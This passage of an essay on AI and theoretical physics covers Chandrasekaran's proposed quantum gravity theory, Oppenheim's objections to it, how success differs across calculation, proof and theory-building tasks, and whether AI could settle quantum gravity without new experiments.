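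Expanding in G can produce an infinity even when the quantity being calculated is finite. For any positive G, the area under the curve 1/(x(1 + Gx)) from x = 1 to infinity is ln(1 + 1/G), which is about 4.6 for G = 0.01. But the first term of the expansion in G is the area under 1/x, which is infinite. A full theory has to establish whether all the infinities of real gravity arise this way.

Chandrasekaran also derives the entropy of a black hole, including a small correction to the area rule. The correction is (106/45) ln s, where s is a quarter of the horizon's area in Planck units. For a black hole with the Sun's mass, it adds about 418 to an entropy of 10⁷⁷. Ashoke Sen had already found the same coefficient by another method. The agreement is limited support for the proposal because the derivation uses a standard one-loop formula for gravitons on a curved background. It tests whether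 the proposal handles large black holes consistently but provides little information about distances near the Planck length.

### Oppenheim's objections

The next day Oppenheim (2026) published a critique titled *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and considers the classical part of the work sound, but concludes that the paper "doesn't even come close" to a quantum theory of gravity.

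His broadest complaint is about the strategy, canonical quantisation, which takes a classical theory and replaces its variables with operators. The order of multiplication matters for operators but not for ordinary numbers, so a single classical theory can lead to many quantum ones. For a position x and a momentum p, for example, two reasonable quantum versions of x²p² are the average of x²p² and p²x², and the square of (xp + px)/2, which differ by 3ħ²/4. Einstein's theory involves far more such choices, and physicists have no experiment to decide between them.

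Solving the restrictions before quantising also means choosing how to solve them. Oppenheim expects different methods to give different quantum theories, none of which would necessarily agree with the older approach of quantising first and imposing the restrictions afterwards. He faults the paper for not checking this.

He then applies three tests that any candidate theory should pass:

- **Does it give the right entropy by counting states?** Oppenheim answers that the paper uses an older continuation argument instead of a count, and that the proof of a finite number of states assumes a finite sum at the outset. Chandrasekaran does estimate how many states lie below a given area, but he infers the number from that same sum, so the estimate cannot answer the objection.
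- **Does it have the symmetry of general relativity, under which the choice of coordinates makes no difference?** Oppenheim says the paper imposes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms. Chandrasekaran's introduction promises such a demonstration in an appendix, so here the two disagree about whether an argument succeeds.
- **Does it reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are small?** Chandrasekaran derives Einstein's equations in this limit. Oppenheim objects that the derivation needs an energy operator that the paper never constructs.

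Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to canonical quantisation and compare the paper with each. They judged that, of the 21 obstacles they listed, the paper solves one minor one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. This tally deserves less weight than the three tests because it counts trivial and fatal obstacles equally, and Oppenheim had not checked every detail. He also has a rival theory in which gravity is not quantum, though his objections do not depend on it.

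Chandrasekaran does not seem to have published a reply by early December. In atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), another physicist discussed the paper at length with Claude and likewise concluded that important issues need attention before anyone claims success. He said he had only skimmed the paper. Until someone works through the appendices line by line, it is fair to call the paper an unproven proposal with specific gaps that its author could try to fill.

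### Three kinds of task

It would be a mistake to put Chandrasekaran's paper and Claude's results on one scale of difficulty, because success means something different in each.

| Task | Examples | What would show that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a defined calculation | the value of b; the nine-loop amplitude | independent calculations that agree |
| Prove a limit | the simplest modular bootstrap | a proof in which every step follows |
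| Propose a theory | gravity quantised on null cones | a consistent theory that also matches nature |

AI models have become very good at the first kind. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 90 per cent on the theoretical physics test described earlier, but that score understated its ability. Suvrat Raju and his colleagues examined the failures and found that most of the errors were in the human solutions. Kagan-Kans reports that Astra had solved 49 of the 50 problems, for less than $3 each on average. At that success rate, the chance of getting ten such parts right without any checks rises from 35 to about 82 per cent. Raju thinks tests of well-defined calculations have reached their ceiling. Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that physicists now use AI for calculations that "in the past were maybe too long", a description that fits b well.

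Proving a limit is different because there is no set procedure to follow. Physicists knew what conditions an exact bootstrap limit would have to satisfy, but not which argument would prove it. The graviton result falls between these two kinds of task, because GPT-5.2 Pro had a closely related paper to follow but still had to find a technique that worked for gravity.

A proposed theory can be wrong even if every calculation in it is correct, because one of its assumptions may be false. Even if Astra did its part of Chandrasekaran's paper perfectly, all of Oppenheim's main objections could remain. Proof-checking software can't rule out this kind of mistake, because it can't confirm that a theory's axioms describe gravity.

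People also chose the question in each case. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself at a meeting covered by Physics World, argued that asking good questions is the essence of physics and still entirely human. He said that language models give the consensus answer, while physicists do their best work when they depart from it. The graviton result is a partial counterexample, since it contradicts the textbook answer of zero. But people had overturned the consensus for gluons before they gave the model the graviton problem.

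### Can AI settle quantum gravity without experiments?

Some physicists think that better AI models will not be enough to solve quantum gravity. Farmer (2026) argues in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* that a physical theory, unlike a mathematical proof, has to agree with observation. A theory can be flawless and still describe a universe that isn't ours, such as AdS space. Physicists already have several candidate theories of quantum gravity but lack data that would favour one of them, so a model that produced another candidate, even a better one, would only add to the list.

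Von Hippel is sceptical for a different reason. In *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (4 gravitons, 2026), he pokes fun at people who imagine AI solving quantum gravity and then supplying teleporters. He writes that it is not obvious which research is best. If experts cannot agree on what progress would look like, it is hard to train or direct a model to make it.

Farmer's conclusion, which he applies equally to human theorists, is right, but the data need not be new. His own example is the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about this discrepancy for decades when Einstein derived it from general relativity without adjusting anything to fit, and the derivation was immediately strong evidence for his theory.

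Physics has many unexplained numbers like that today. The Standard Model, the theory of all the known particles and forces except gravity, contains about twenty constants that physicists can only measure. One, the fine-structure constant, sets the strength of electromagnetism and is about 1/137.036. If an AI model found a theory of quantum gravity that gave this constant correctly to ten digits, with no adjustable parameters, few physicists would wait for a new particle collider before taking it seriously. Chandrasekaran's proposal could not pass such a test in its present form, because it contains no matter.

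Some new experiments may also be feasible. Several groups hope to test whether gravity can entangle two tiny masses, which would require delicate equipment but energies far below the Planck energy. A positive result would be strong evidence against theories like Oppenheim's, in which gravity is classical. It would not distinguish string theory from loop quantum gravity, since both predict the entanglement.

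A theory that matches known numbers can still be wrong, and AI makes misleading matches easier to find. Arthur Eddington, who helped to confirm general relativity during the eclipse of 1919, later argued from pure theory that the inverse of the fine-structure constant was exactly 136. When measurements came out closer to 137, he found an argument for 137. A model can try far more formulas than Eddington could. The chance that a random formula matches ten digits is about one in ten billion, so a model that tried ten billion formulas would probably find a match by luck. To trust a match, physicists would need to know how many formulas the model had tried, or see the theory predict something that nobody had measured yet.
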